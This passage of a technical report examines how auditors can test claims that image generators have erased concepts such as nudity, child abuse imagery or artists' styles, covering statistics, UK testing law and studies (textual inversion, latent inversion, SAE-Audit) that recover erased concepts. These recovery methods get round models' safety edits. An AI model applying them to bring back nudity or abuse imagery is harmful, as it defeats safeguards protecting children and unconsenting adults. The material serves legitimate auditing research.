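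EraseEval would need adapting for a closed generator. All four scores compare the edited model with the original, so the company would have to provide a second unfiltered endpoint, for the original. It may not want to, and a company that filtered its training data may never have had such a model. Without the original, the tester can still count how often the concept appears, but cannot tell whether a prompt that only alludes to the concept would ever have produced it. The tester could use an open model in place of the original to select prompts, although the two models may respond to different allusions.

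The detection step also misses some cases. Fuchi and Takagi generated five images per prompt, and a concept that appears in a fifth of the images for some prompt has a one-in-three chance of appearing in none of the five. They note that generating up to 100 images would be more reliable, and their evaluation cost only about $30. Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false alarms but increases misses. If each detector catches 90 per cent of cases and their errors are independent, both will catch the concept in only 81 per cent. Commercial captioning models may also refuse to describe some pictures, which would be a serious obstacle in a test for nudity.

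All these prompts are readable sentences of the kind a person might type. Optimised inputs, which the next section covers, are a harsher test.

### What 3,000 clean images establish

Suppose the testers draw prompts at random from an agreed pool, make one image from each through the raw endpoint, and find no golf balls in 3,000 images. After $n$ clean images, the 95 per cent upper bound on the true rate $p$ is about $3/n$, which approximates the earlier calculation. Here that is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent.

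The calculation assumes that the testers recognise every golf ball. If their classifier catches only 90 per cent, it detects them at a rate of $0.9p$, so the bound on the true rate $p$ rises to 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11 per cent. If it catches 81 per cent, as the paired detectors above do, the bound is about 0.12 per cent. The testers should measure the catch rate on images like those the edited model makes, since a half-erased golf ball is harder to recognise than a photograph of one.

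Using several images per prompt weakens the result, because images from the same prompt tend to resemble each other. If the 3,000 images came from 600 prompts, five from each, and every prompt either always or never produced a golf ball, the testers would have only 600 independent observations, and the bound would be 0.5 per cent.

At a rate of 0.1 per cent, a generator that makes ten million images a day would produce 10,000 images of golf balls a day. The true number could be anything from zero to 10,000, and the upper figure assumes that users' prompts resemble those in the pool. If every prompt in the pool was an attempt to get a golf ball, and only 1 per cent of users' prompts are, the limit falls to 100 a day, before any filter removes some of them. To lower the limit to one a day without relying on that difference in prompts, the testers would need about 30 million clean images, equal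 to three days of the generator's output.

The bound holds only for the prompts sampled. If every prompt in the pool names Van Gogh, testers could generate another 30,000 images without discovering that the model still imitates his style when a prompt merely alludes to him. After a few thousand images, they would probably learn more by widening the range of prompts. A company will tend to prefer a pool taken from ordinary user traffic, while its critics will want one written to provoke failures. The two pools measure different things, so there is a good case for publishing a separate bound for each.

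If the classifier detects a golf ball, the testers should look at the picture themselves, because even a very good classifier will raise some false alarms in 3,000 images. One confirmed golf ball refutes an absolute claim but is much weaker evidence against a claim that golf balls are rare, since the upper bound on their rate after one hit in 3,000 is still about 0.16 per cent.

### When the evidence is itself illegal

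For some concepts, a tester who gets the model to generate the concept commits a crime. The British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* confirms that it is already illegal to create, possess or distribute child sexual abuse images, including those made with AI. *Government launches effort to stop deep-fake child sexual abuse images at source*, in Today's Family Lawyer, reports that this liability prevented developers from carrying out safety tests on their models. Testers cannot know beforehand that a run will produce no illegal images. One such image would show that the failure rate is not zero, but measuring the rate may require several.

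The risk extends to images of adults. According to Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks*, creating or requesting an intimate image of an adult without their consent has been a crime in the UK since 6 February 2026. Reuters' approach of using photographs of willing colleagues would presumably remain lawful, because there is no offence if the person consented or the tester reasonably believed they had. A tester who used photographs of strangers would face much greater legal risk.

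The government proposed a way around this problem on 12 November 2025, in an amendment to a bill before Parliament. Its announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, promised ministers powers to designate AI developers and charities as authorised testers. It named the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such images online and works to have them removed. IWF reports of AI-generated abuse material had risen from 199 to 426 in a year, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025). The government also planned an expert group to design safeguards against leaks and to protect testers' wellbeing. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* says the aim is to let testers assess models before release.

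### What the British law provides

The bill received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026 as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Much of it still depends on later regulations, according to *Crime and Policing Act*, a briefing for police forces by the law firm DWF. The testing provisions depend on such regulations. Section 111, in force since 29 June, allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised people a defence to certain offences, but the Act itself authorises nobody. By December 2026 there was no clear public sign that the government had made any, and until it does, no tester can rely on this defence.

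The power covers tests of whether a technology "may be used to create, or facilitate the creation of, prohibited material", and investigations of whether someone built or adapted it for that purpose. The offences listed in section 112 include making indecent images of children, possessing extreme pornography, and creating or requesting fake intimate images of adults. Regulations could therefore protect someone who repeated the Grok tests with photographs of strangers, although doing so would raise ethical problems.

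The Act does not limit who may receive an authorisation. The government's announcement gives developers and child protection charities as examples, but a university or a commercial auditor could also qualify. Ministers can attach conditions, charge fees to recover their costs, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The regulations may also make breaching the conditions a crime punishable with a fine. For a test of an absolute claim, one sensible condition would be that testers stop at the first confirmed image.

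Section 111 gives testers no power to inspect models. It does not oblige a company to open a raw endpoint, switch off a filter or even reply to a tester's letter. Early coverage differed: MLex's *AI developers to face new UK testing rules* (2025) reported that developers would face new obligations and that approved testers would have the power to inspect models. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the Home Office minister Lord Hanson told the House of Lords that the amendments introduced a defence for authorised persons, which describes the final text much more accurately.

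The scheme would therefore help developers most, because they already have the model and lack only the legal protection. That would be an improvement, because companies could find and fix failures they currently have to guess at. But outsiders would still have to trust a company's account of its own product. An authorised charity without the company's cooperation would have less to fear from prosecutors, but could test only the public product, with its filters in place. Outsiders would benefit most if the company invited an authorised charity to use an unfiltered endpoint and let it publish the results. British law would permit this once regulations exist, but would not require it.

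A company that hosts the endpoint has legal worries too, because its servers would create the images and might store them. It would probably want its own authorisation, or regulations that clearly cover hosts. An undertaking not to keep logs would protect the company as well as the tester's prompts. The same Act also makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, adapt or supply a tool for generating child sexual abuse images, though this offence was not yet in force in August 2026. The government wrote in the factsheet that the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. It probably doesn't cover a general model with its filters off for a test, but a cautious company might want that confirmed in writing. Section 112 includes this offence in its list, so the regulations could confirm it.

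The British government's AI Security Institute also relies on voluntary arrangements to test leading AI models before release. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in August 2026 that he would consider regulation to force such testing if it were needed, according to ITPro's *Reports*. Two months later, after the US government had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models until American officials cleared them, he announced that the institute would keep its access. Asked how durable the arrangement was, he replied that anyone relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports. This dispute concerned the security risks of the most capable models, but testers' access to an image generator's raw endpoint would depend on the same kind of goodwill.

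### American testers and American servers

In the United States, federal law bars producing sexual images of children, and no federal scheme seems to let officials authorise outsiders to make them for a test. Prosecutors might well decline to charge a careful researcher, but few universities or charities would want to rely on that. American testers can lawfully measure a substitute, such as how often the model draws nude adults. A model that never draws them is less likely to produce most kinds of abuse image. If it does draw them, as a product sold with an adult mode would, testers learn little from this about whether it would produce sexual images of children.

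The gap could affect British testers as well. The defence in section 111 applies only to offences under the laws of England and Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland. If an authorised tester in London sends a prompt to an unfiltered endpoint in Virginia, the image is generated on an American machine, and British authorisation is no defence to a charge under American law. The tester and the company could reduce this risk by running the model on servers in Britain, but the company would then have to copy its weights there and would want to be sure nobody could steal them.

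## Embedding and gradient access: the M-ErasureBench experiments

A raw endpoint accepts only text, so testers can try only the embeddings that some prompt produces. The denoising model receives each embedding as an array of numbers, and most possible arrays correspond to nothing anyone could type. If the company lets testers submit embeddings directly, they can look for one that the edit missed without having to find a prompt that produces it.

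Trying arrays at random would not work. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the embedding of one short word has 768 numbers. A tester using trial and error would have to run the model at least 768 times, changing one number at a time, to learn which way to adjust each. With gradient access, the tester can find all 768 directions in a single calculation that takes about as much computation as a few runs, and can repeat it after each adjustment.

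A successful search counts against the weight-level claim but not the model-level claim, because nobody can type a learned embedding.

### Searching for an embedding

The usual search is textual inversion, which its inventors designed for people who want to add a subject of their own to an image generator. The tester adds a made-up word to the model's vocabulary and collects pictures of the concept. At each step the tester adds known noise to the latent of one picture, has the edited model predict that noise in response to the made-up word, and adjusts the word's embedding to reduce the error:

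$$v_* = \arg\min_v \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, v, t)\rVert^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise the tester added, $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the edited model's prediction and $v$ is the embedding. The model's weights stay fixed. An embedding that helps the model remove noise from pictures of golf balls will usually also help it generate new ones from pure noise.

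Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, ran this search against seven erasure methods. Across ten kinds of object, a classifier recognised the erased object in 9.9 per cent of images when the prompt named it, and in 57.9 per cent when the prompt used the learned embedding instead. The results varied widely between objects. Erased Stable Diffusion had reduced the recognition rate to zero for both parachutes and golf balls, but the search brought parachutes back in 94.2 per cent of images and golf balls in 28.6 per cent. Cassette players came back in 6.2 per cent, almost the same as the unedited model's 6.4 per cent, so the low figure does not show that the edit succeeded.

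Pham and colleagues assumed that the tester knows which erasure method the company used. This knowledge matters because two of the seven methods steer the picture during generation instead of changing the weights. The standard search failed against both, so they had to redesign it to account for the steering. A company that provided gradients but kept its method secret could therefore pass the test even if its model could still generate the concept. The search also needs pictures of the concept, which rules it out for child sexual abuse images unless the law allows the tester to hold them.

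### Working backwards from a picture

Latent inversion looks for the starting noise instead of the embedding. Given a picture of a golf ball, the tester calculates the starting noise that would have led the model to generate it, then checks whether the edited model generates it from that noise.

This is possible because some samplers, the procedures that run the denoising steps, add no fresh randomness along the way, so a given starting latent always leads to the same picture. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, used a sampler of this kind, called DDIM, and ran its steps approximately in reverse:

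$$x_{t+1} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{t+1}}{\bar\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon\right) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\,\epsilon$$

The symbol $\epsilon$ now stands for the noise the model predicts in $x_t$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as noise replaces the picture.

Suppose one entry of the latent is 1.0 at a step where $\bar\alpha$ is 0.64, the next noisier step has $\bar\alpha$ = 0.36, and the model predicts noise of 0.5. Subtracting the predicted noise leaves 1.0 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Rescaling that to 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.525 and adding 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 gives 0.925. On the way back, the model makes a new prediction from 0.925. If it predicts 0.5 again, the entry returns to exactly 1.0, but if it predicts 0.6, the entry ends up at about 0.953. Real steps are much smaller, but there are typically 50 of them and the errors accumulate.

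The calculation needs no gradients, but the tester has to see the model's noise predictions at every step and choose the starting latent. No ordinary image product offers either.

### The M-ErasureBench experiments

Weng and colleagues edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 with three erasure methods: Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), UCE and Receler. UCE calculates new values for the cross-attention layers without further training. Receler adds small components and trains them against hostile prompts. The researchers erased ten broad concepts, one at a time: airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks.

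For each concept, M-ErasureBench used five simple prompts with 30 random seeds each, which makes 150 images per test. The unedited model's images served as the reference pictures for both kinds of search. The concept reproduction rate is the percentage of the edited model's images in which an object detector found the concept.

This study uses "white-box" and "black-box" in unusual ways. In the white-box tests, the researchers learned the embedding or inverted the latent on the edited model. In the black-box tests, they did so on the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then gave the result to the edited model. The black-box tests still require an edited model that accepts embeddings or latents, so they would count as grey-box access in Casper and colleagues' scheme. They also require a copy of the original model, which outsiders do not have for a closed generator.

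| Input | Computed on | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming the concept | – | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Hostile prompt | – | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned embedding | Unedited model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Learned embedding, noise added to the reference pictures | Unedited model | 74.0% | 54.2% | 15.1% |
| Learned embedding | Edited model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Inverted latent, empty prompt | Unedited model | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
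| Inverted latent, empty prompt | Edited model | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Inverted latent, prompt "image" | Unedited model | 40.7% | 58.9% | 44.8% |
| Inverted latent, prompt "image" | Edited model | 70.7% | 74.7% | 77.3% |
| Inverted latent, prompt "object" | Unedited model | 53.1% | 36.9% | 54.4% |
| Inverted latent, prompt "object" | Edited model | 55.7% | 47.9% | 56.9% |
| Inverted latent, prompt naming the concept | Unedited model | 39.5% | 34.7% | 28.0% |
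| Inverted latent, prompt naming the concept | Edited model | 57.5% | 91.2% | 59.7% |

The unedited model showed the concept in 96.1 per cent of images when the prompt named it, so all three edits had a large effect on ordinary prompts. But the results in the table's first row are enough to refute an absolute model-level claim, and obtaining them requires no special access. Automobiles were the worst case, appearing in 44 to 59 per cent of images depending on the method. The more elaborate tests matter when a company makes the weight-level claim, or when text prompts produce the concept so rarely that the company could plausibly call it gone.

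Birds erased with UCE come close to that. The edited model drew a bird for 5 of the 150 ordinary prompts. When the prompt named the bird and the latents had been inverted on the unedited model, it drew one in 17 of 150 images (11.3 per cent). When the latents had been inverted on the edited model instead, it drew one in 136 (90.7 per cent), almost the unedited model's rate of 92.7 per cent on ordinary prompts. A tester with only the unedited model would therefore probably report that the edit had mostly worked, while a tester with the edited model's own noise predictions would report that it had barely worked.

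The gap nearly disappears when the prompt is empty, with rates for birds of 92.7 per cent using the unedited model's latents and 91.3 per cent using the edited model's. This is probably because UCE changes only how the prompt influences the picture, so without a prompt the edited model behaves much like the original. When the prompt names the bird, the edit pushes the picture away from birds. A latent from the unedited model does not correct for that push, whereas inversion on the edited model can build a correction into the starting noise. A tester therefore has to report both the prompt and the type of access, because either can change the verdict.

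The contrast is even sharper with learned embeddings. After Receler erased cats, embeddings learned on the unedited model produced no cats in 150 images, which by the rule used earlier puts the true rate for such embeddings below about 2 per cent. Embeddings learned on the edited model produced cats in 59 of 150. For dogs, the counts were 2 and 138. Receler had held up well against hostile prompts, which resemble those in its training, but this did not guarantee that it would resist a search using the edited model's own gradients.

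A tester of a closed generator might try a similar open model as a stand-in. Weng and colleagues inverted latents on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and passed them to the edited versions of 1.4 with an empty prompt. The concept appeared in 89.9 per cent of images for ESD, 78.1 for UCE and 90.5 for Receler. They write that these rates were higher than with latents from the unedited 1.4, which is true for ESD and Receler, but UCE's rate fell from 95.2. Because the two versions are very similar, the experiment provides little evidence about whether a latent from Stable Diffusion would reproduce the concept in a commercial model with a different architecture.

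M-ErasureBench also proposes a defence called IRECE. Partway through generation, IRECE locates the part of the latent associated with the concept and replaces it with fresh noise. In the white-box inversion test with an empty prompt, it reduced the rates to 35.1 per cent for ESD, 54.5 for UCE and 42.2 for Receler. IRECE leaves the weights unchanged, so a company could cite it to support a system-level claim but not a weight-level one. The company would have to switch it off, along with the filters, for a test of the model itself.

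### Steering away from a concept and destroying it

The gap between ordinary prompts and learned embeddings suggests that many edits achieve only what Lu and colleagues call guidance-based avoidance, rather than destruction-based removal, which makes pictures of the concept unlikely whatever the input. They tested seven methods on ten objects and three artistic styles, using several different kinds of searches, or "probes".

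| Method | Concept named | Learned embedding | Optimised prompt | Completion of a started picture | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
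| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |

Each figure is the share of images in which a classifier recognised the concept, so lower is better in every column except the last. Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at drawing the concept. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more readily, then moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction. STEREO and RECE search for inputs that bring the concept back and edit the model to resist them.

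All seven methods look good in the first column. They differ when tested with learned embeddings, and the three that resist best also do the most damage to unrelated pictures. This makes a clean result harder to interpret, because a model that has become bad at drawing in general will pass any search for golf balls. A tester should always check unrelated concepts before crediting a company with removal.

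Different probes also give different results for the same method. Learned embeddings did not raise gradient ascent's rate at all, but optimised prompts raised it to 6.5 per cent. STEREO did well until Lu and colleagues ran the first 10 of 50 denoising steps on the unedited model and the rest on the edited one. They concede that the line between avoidance and destruction is not absolute, and they recommend a varied set of probes. A search that fails to find the concept therefore gives some support to the claim that it was removed from the weights, but can't confirm it, because another search may find it.

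Some of the probes deserve less weight. In an inpainting test, the researchers covered the middle of a picture of the concept and had the edited model fill it in. The classifier recognised the concept in 62 to 69 per cent of the results, against 78 per cent for the unedited model. But the mask covered only about a fifth of the picture, and the classifier also saw the rest, so a church could be recognisable however badly the model filled the hole. The extra-noise probe adds random noise after each denoising step, and the researchers kept the best of 24 images per prompt. Selection alone could explain much of its success, since a model that showed the concept in 1.3 per cent of independent images would show it at least once in about 27 per cent of sets of 24.

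### Whether the search finds the concept or supplies it

The company could object that the tester supplied the concept, since both textual inversion and latent inversion start from pictures of it. If the learned embedding amounts to a description of a golf ball ("small, white, round, dimpled"), a model that had never seen one might still draw something the classifier accepts. The objection is stronger for an inverted latent, which has as many numbers as the compressed picture and could contain the picture itself.

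Weng and colleagues accept part of this point, writing that an inverted latent "inherently preserves concept-related information". The objection also applies to some extent to their embeddings, because they learned each one from a single reference picture. Lu and colleagues trained their embedding on 100 pictures, which makes it harder for the embedding to encode any particular one.

As with further training, the tester could compare the edited model with a similar model that never learned the concept. The tester would run the search on both, using the same reference pictures and number of steps. If the search produced golf balls in 60 per cent of images from the edited model and 55 per cent from the comparison model, the result would be almost no evidence about what the edit left behind. If the rates were 60 and 5 per cent, most of the recovered golf balls would have to come from something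 in the edited weights.

Pham and colleagues ran this control for learned embeddings. They trained two small diffusion models on handwritten digits, one of them without zeros, and then searched for an embedding that would produce a zero. The search worked worse on the model trained without zeros. They also searched for embeddings of four film characters in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Sonic and Miles Morales appear often in LAION-5B, a large public collection of web images that they used to check what the model had probably been trained on, while Gwen Stacy and Spiderman 2099 appear rarely or not at all. The search did significantly worse on the second pair.

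This is evidence that textual inversion depends on what the model has learned, but it is weak. The researchers show sample pictures from the control but give no success rate for it, so nobody can subtract that rate from the 57.9 per cent they found for erased objects. Handwritten digits are also far simpler than photographs, and a model trained without zeros has still been trained on the curves in other digits.

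The results from Lu and colleagues provide indirect support. Their search recovered the concept in 71.2 per cent of images after UCE but only 6.2 per cent after Task Vector, although the Task Vector models could still draw most unrelated concepts. If the embedding supplied the whole concept, the search should have recovered it much more often after Task Vector. A model that never learned the concept would still be a better test, because Task Vector may also have damaged the features that a description would rely on, such as roundness or dimples.

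*TINA+* (2026) reports that inverted latents can fail the control, because inversion with an empty prompt can produce recognisable images of the target even on a randomly initialised diffusion model, which has learned nothing. Successful regeneration alone is therefore "insufficient evidence" that the edited model kept any knowledge of the concept. Inversion can also fail on the unedited model because errors accumulate, so a failed regeneration does not show that the concept was removed. *TINA+* proposes accepting only starting latents whose path to the picture is consistent with how a diffusion model normally generates images.

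In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) had tried to deal with the problem by measuring how ordinary the recovered latents were. They inverted pictures of six concepts on models each edited with one of nine erasure methods. They then calculated how likely each latent was under the distribution from which the model normally draws its starting noise, and compared the results with those for ordinary photographs of other things. A ratio of 1 means that the erased concept's latents are as close to normal starting noise as the ordinary photographs' latents are. The highest ratio was 2.49, for parachutes on a model edited with ESD, and many edited models scored about the same as the unedited one.

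As a partial control, they cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them and inverted the result to get its latent. That latent had a negative log-likelihood of 23,890, against 23,050 for the intact church (lower means more likely), and the scrambled picture's reconstruction was poor. Normal starting noise for this model scores about 23,250, give or take 90, so the scrambled picture's latent was unusual.

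This likelihood is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because for the standard normal distribution it depends only on the latent's overall magnitude, not on how the numbers are arranged. The compressed picture of a golf ball, rescaled to the right magnitude, would count as an ordinary draw. Rusanovsky and colleagues did not run their search on a model that had never seen the concept, and neither Lu and colleagues nor Weng and colleagues report doing so.

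The rates above 90 per cent for white-box latent inversion, the most dramatic in M-ErasureBench, are therefore weak evidence that erased models still hold the concept. The rates for learned embeddings are better evidence, because an embedding can store far less of a picture and Pham and colleagues found that the search for one works poorly on subjects the model doesn't know. A measured control rate would make them much more convincing.

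Training a second commercial image model without golf balls would be very expensive. As a cheaper control, the tester could invent an object after the model's training ended, photograph it, and run the same search for it on the company's edited model. If the search produces the invented object as readily as the erased one, the tester can conclude little. The two objects should be equally hard to describe, or the comparison will be biased.

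### What a provider could open up, and what it would give away

All these researchers worked on open models, so they had no need to measure what their access would reveal about a closed one. The risks to a company must therefore be inferred, and they differ a good deal between forms of access.

The smallest step beyond a raw endpoint is for the company to accept an embedding in place of a prompt and return the image. Beyond the images, the company would have to disclose only the embedding's size and format, which might indicate which text encoder the model uses. But without gradients, the tester must borrow embeddings from a similar model or search for them by trial and error, and the Receler results for cats show how misleading borrowed embeddings can be.

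The company could also calculate gradients on its own machines and return them, which is part of what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. The weights would stay with the company, but gradients carry information about them. If a model's output were 3a + 5b, the gradient with respect to a and b would be 3 and 5, which are the model's weights. In a deep network, each gradient combines weights from many layers, so it reveals no single weight directly, though many gradients together might help a competitor train an imitation.

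The company can limit this by capping the number of steps. Pham and colleagues used 1,000 steps for most searches. At 768 numbers per gradient, one such search would return 768,000 numbers, less than a thousandth of the roughly 860 million weights in Stable Diffusion 1.4's denoising model. The M-ErasureBench design would return far more, about 173 million numbers per concept, because it uses 1,500 steps for each of 150 pictures.

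Latent inversion would expose more of the model than a search for an embedding, and would be less useful. Each noise prediction in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16,384 numbers, so inverting a single picture over 50 steps would return about 819,000, more than an entire embedding search. These numbers are also examples of the denoising model's inputs and outputs, which someone trying to copy it would want. Given the results on randomly initialised models, a company would have good grounds to refuse latent inversion and offer gradients for embeddings instead.

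A more cautious company could run the whole search itself on pictures the tester supplies and return only the final images. This would reveal little more than a raw endpoint does. It would also keep the learned embedding private, which matters for concepts such as nudity because anyone who obtained the embedding could use it wherever the model accepts embeddings. Pham and colleagues found that embeddings learned on edited models even worked on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4.

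The tester would then have to trust the company to search the right model and not to stop too early. To check the search, the tester could request the same one for something the company never removed, such as tennis balls. If the search can't produce tennis balls either, its failure to produce golf balls isn't evidence that the company removed them. A company that wanted to cheat could still run the tennis-ball search properly and cut the golf-ball search short.

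## Reading the weights: the SAE-Audit experiments

A tester who has the weights doesn't have to trust the company to run a search properly. The tester can also alter the model's activations while it generates an image, or train the model further and see whether the concept returns, and the weight-level claim covers both tests.

None of the weights has a label, so nobody can find the concept of a golf ball by reading through the file. To inspect the weights, an auditor has to run the model and measure or change what happens inside it.

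### Activations and sparse autoencoders

The denoising model is a series of blocks, each of which passes a grid of activations to later blocks. Each position in the grid holds a list of several hundred numbers or more. A single number rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise, because the model uses the same numbers to represent many different things.

A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network trained to unmix the concepts mixed together in a model's activations. It learns a dictionary of features, each a fixed pattern of numbers the same length as an activation, and rewrites every activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Suppose an activation is (3, 1, 2), and the dictionary contains the features (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). Twice the first plus once the second gives (3, 1, 2), so the autoencoder can describe the activation as "2 of the first feature, 1 of the second".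 If the first feature is strong whenever the model draws golf balls and weak otherwise, it is probably related to golf balls.

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) built an audit called SAE-Audit on this idea in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* Their dictionaries had four times as many features as the activation had numbers (5,120 in the largest blocks), and each activation could use at most 32 features.

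### How the audit works

Shi and colleagues tested six erasure methods on 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, for a total of 78 combinations. Five of the methods (ESD-x, UCE, SPEED, MACE and SDErasure) changed only the cross-attention layers, and the sixth, ESD-u, changed only layers outside cross-attention.

The audit starts by confirming that there is something to recover. The researchers wrote 20 pairs of prompts per concept, such as a cat on a busy pavement and a dog on the same pavement, and ran each with ten seeds. They kept a case only if the original model drew a cat for the cat prompt and no cat for the dog prompt, and the edited model drew no cat for the cat prompt.

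Eleven combinations left too few cases to continue, seven of them from SPEED. Across the whole study, the edited model still drew the target in 21 per cent of the 15,600 cases, using prompts that simply named it. An auditor could have found these failures with only a raw endpoint. The 21 per cent figure may overstate the number of obvious failures, because a very faint detection could count. For cats, the cutoff was a detector score of about 0.003, while the later recovery test required 0.25.

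Next, the researchers chose three of the model's 38 usable blocks and trained an autoencoder for each, using activations from the original model only. They then ran both models on the paired prompts and compared how strongly each feature responded to the target. If $\mu_N$ is a feature's average difference between cat and dog prompts in the original model, $s$ is how much that difference varies, and $\mu_E$ is the average difference in the edited model, the feature's score is

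$$V = \frac{|\mu_N|}{s}\,(1 - R), \qquad R = \frac{\mu_E}{\mu_N}\ \text{limited to between 0 and 1}$$

A feature with an original difference of 2.0 that varies by 0.5 starts with a value of 4. If the difference in the edited model is only 0.2, then $R$ is 0.1 and the score is 3.6. If the difference is still 1.8, the score is 0.4. High scores go to features that responded reliably to cats before the edit and hardly respond after it. The researchers took the top ten in each block, 30 in all.

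Finally, they added those features to the edited model's activations while it drew. Leaving out a rescaling, the change is

$$h' = h + \alpha \sum_i \mu_{N,i}\, d_i$$

where $h$ is the activation, $d_i$ is the pattern for feature $i$ and $\alpha$ is a strength setting. The addition was the same at every position, at every denoising step and for every prompt. The weights, prompts and seeds did not change. The researchers set the strength on one type of scene and measured the result on another. As a control, they put the same values on 30 randomly chosen features. They counted a concept as recovered if a detector found it in at least 20 percentage points more images than with the random features, and if a statistical test also favoured the chosen ones.

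### What came back

The SAE-Audit experiments ran the audit twice for each of the 67 remaining combinations, choosing the three blocks differently each time. One run favoured blocks that responded most consistently to the concept, and the other favoured blocks with the largest response relative to background activity. The table shows how many combinations counted as recovered in at least one run.

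| Method | Objects | Artistic styles | Copyrighted content | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| ESD-u | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| UCE | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| SPEED | 3 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| MACE | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| SDErasure | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | – |
| All | 21 of 23 | 5 of 19 | 9 of 20 | 5 of 5 |

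With blocks chosen by relative size, the detector found the target in 68 per cent of images for objects and 66 per cent for nudity, but in only 24 per cent for styles and 17 per cent for copyrighted content. Random features produced the target in at most 5 per cent of images. All five successes with styles were for the pointillist Georges Seurat. No attempt with Van Gogh, Monet or Kirchner met the standard.

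The choice of features mattered. In the runs where blocks were chosen by consistency, adding the features that the edit had weakened brought the target back in 22 per cent of images on average, compared with 4 per cent for features it had left intact.

These counts probably overstate the audit's success. Taking the better of two runs raises the total (the separate totals were 22 and 37), and the researchers had looked at test results while designing the method. They label all these results exploratory for these reasons. They also rebuilt one audit, for cats erased with UCE, and fixed every setting before generating any images of six new types of scene. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images, compared with none of 48 with random features. That gap of 15 percentage points is below their own 20-point standard.

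The first audit of the same combination reached 76 per cent, but it counted only cases where the original model clearly drew a cat. In the new test, the original model drew a cat in only 21 of 48 cases, and the audit brought back about a third as many. The effect is probably real but much smaller than it appeared in the first audit.

A positive detection also doesn't always mean a recognisable picture of the concept. In the runs with blocks chosen by relative size, bicycles scored 100 per cent for every method tested, but bicycle frames filled the picture and the person in the prompt almost always vanished. For Seurat, when the researchers added "a pointillist painting" to the detector's labels, the recovery rate for ESD-x fell from 94 to 19 per cent. The pictures had dots but were not convincing Seurats, which would matter in a dispute about an artist's style. People did recognise many of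 the cats. Three raters looked at 20 images per condition from the cat and UCE combination and recognised a cat in 12 with the chosen features, 2 with random ones and 18 from the original model.

### What the original model supplies

The added values come from the original model, so the audit also has trouble telling stored knowledge from supplied knowledge. To test how much the added features contribute on their own, Shi and colleagues added cat features to a model with cats erased while it responded to dog prompts. A detector found cats in 29 of 40 images, compared with 3 of 40 when random features were added.

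The audit therefore shows that the edited model can still turn an internal signal for "cat" into something like a cat, but not that it could produce that signal itself. The researchers accept this and write that how much information is left after erasure remains unresolved.

The control suggested for learned embeddings, a comparison with a model that never learned the concept, is much harder here. Separately trained models arrange their activations differently, so features from one would mean little in the other, and the second model's failure to draw a cat would not show whether it had learned the concept.

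Still, a weight-level claim means that nobody can recover the concept by changing the activations. If recognisable cats return when a tester adds 30 features, the claim is false as worded, even if the edited weights stored only the ability to draw a cat on instruction. A company could avoid this by making a narrower claim, such as that nobody can recover the concept without information from the original model.

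The failures with styles are even weaker evidence about removal than the successes with objects. The researchers write that a null result is "never a certificate that the concept is gone". A cruder intervention added the whole average difference between the two sets of prompts, without selecting any features. It met a similar standard for 9 of the 14 combinations involving Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, though it restored the brushwork and not the composition. After erasure with ESD-x, learned embeddings brought back Van Gogh's style in every test image.

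Learned embeddings were also stronger overall. They recovered 56 of the 67 combinations, compared with 40 for SAE-Audit, and they need only gradient access to the model. However, they also need reference pictures of the concept (25 for each combination in this study), which themselves supply some information. An embedding search is probably the better first test for someone who mainly wants to refute a removal claim. SAE-Audit needs no search against the edited model's gradients, and it gives some indication of where the edit took effect.

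### Why the tester needs both models

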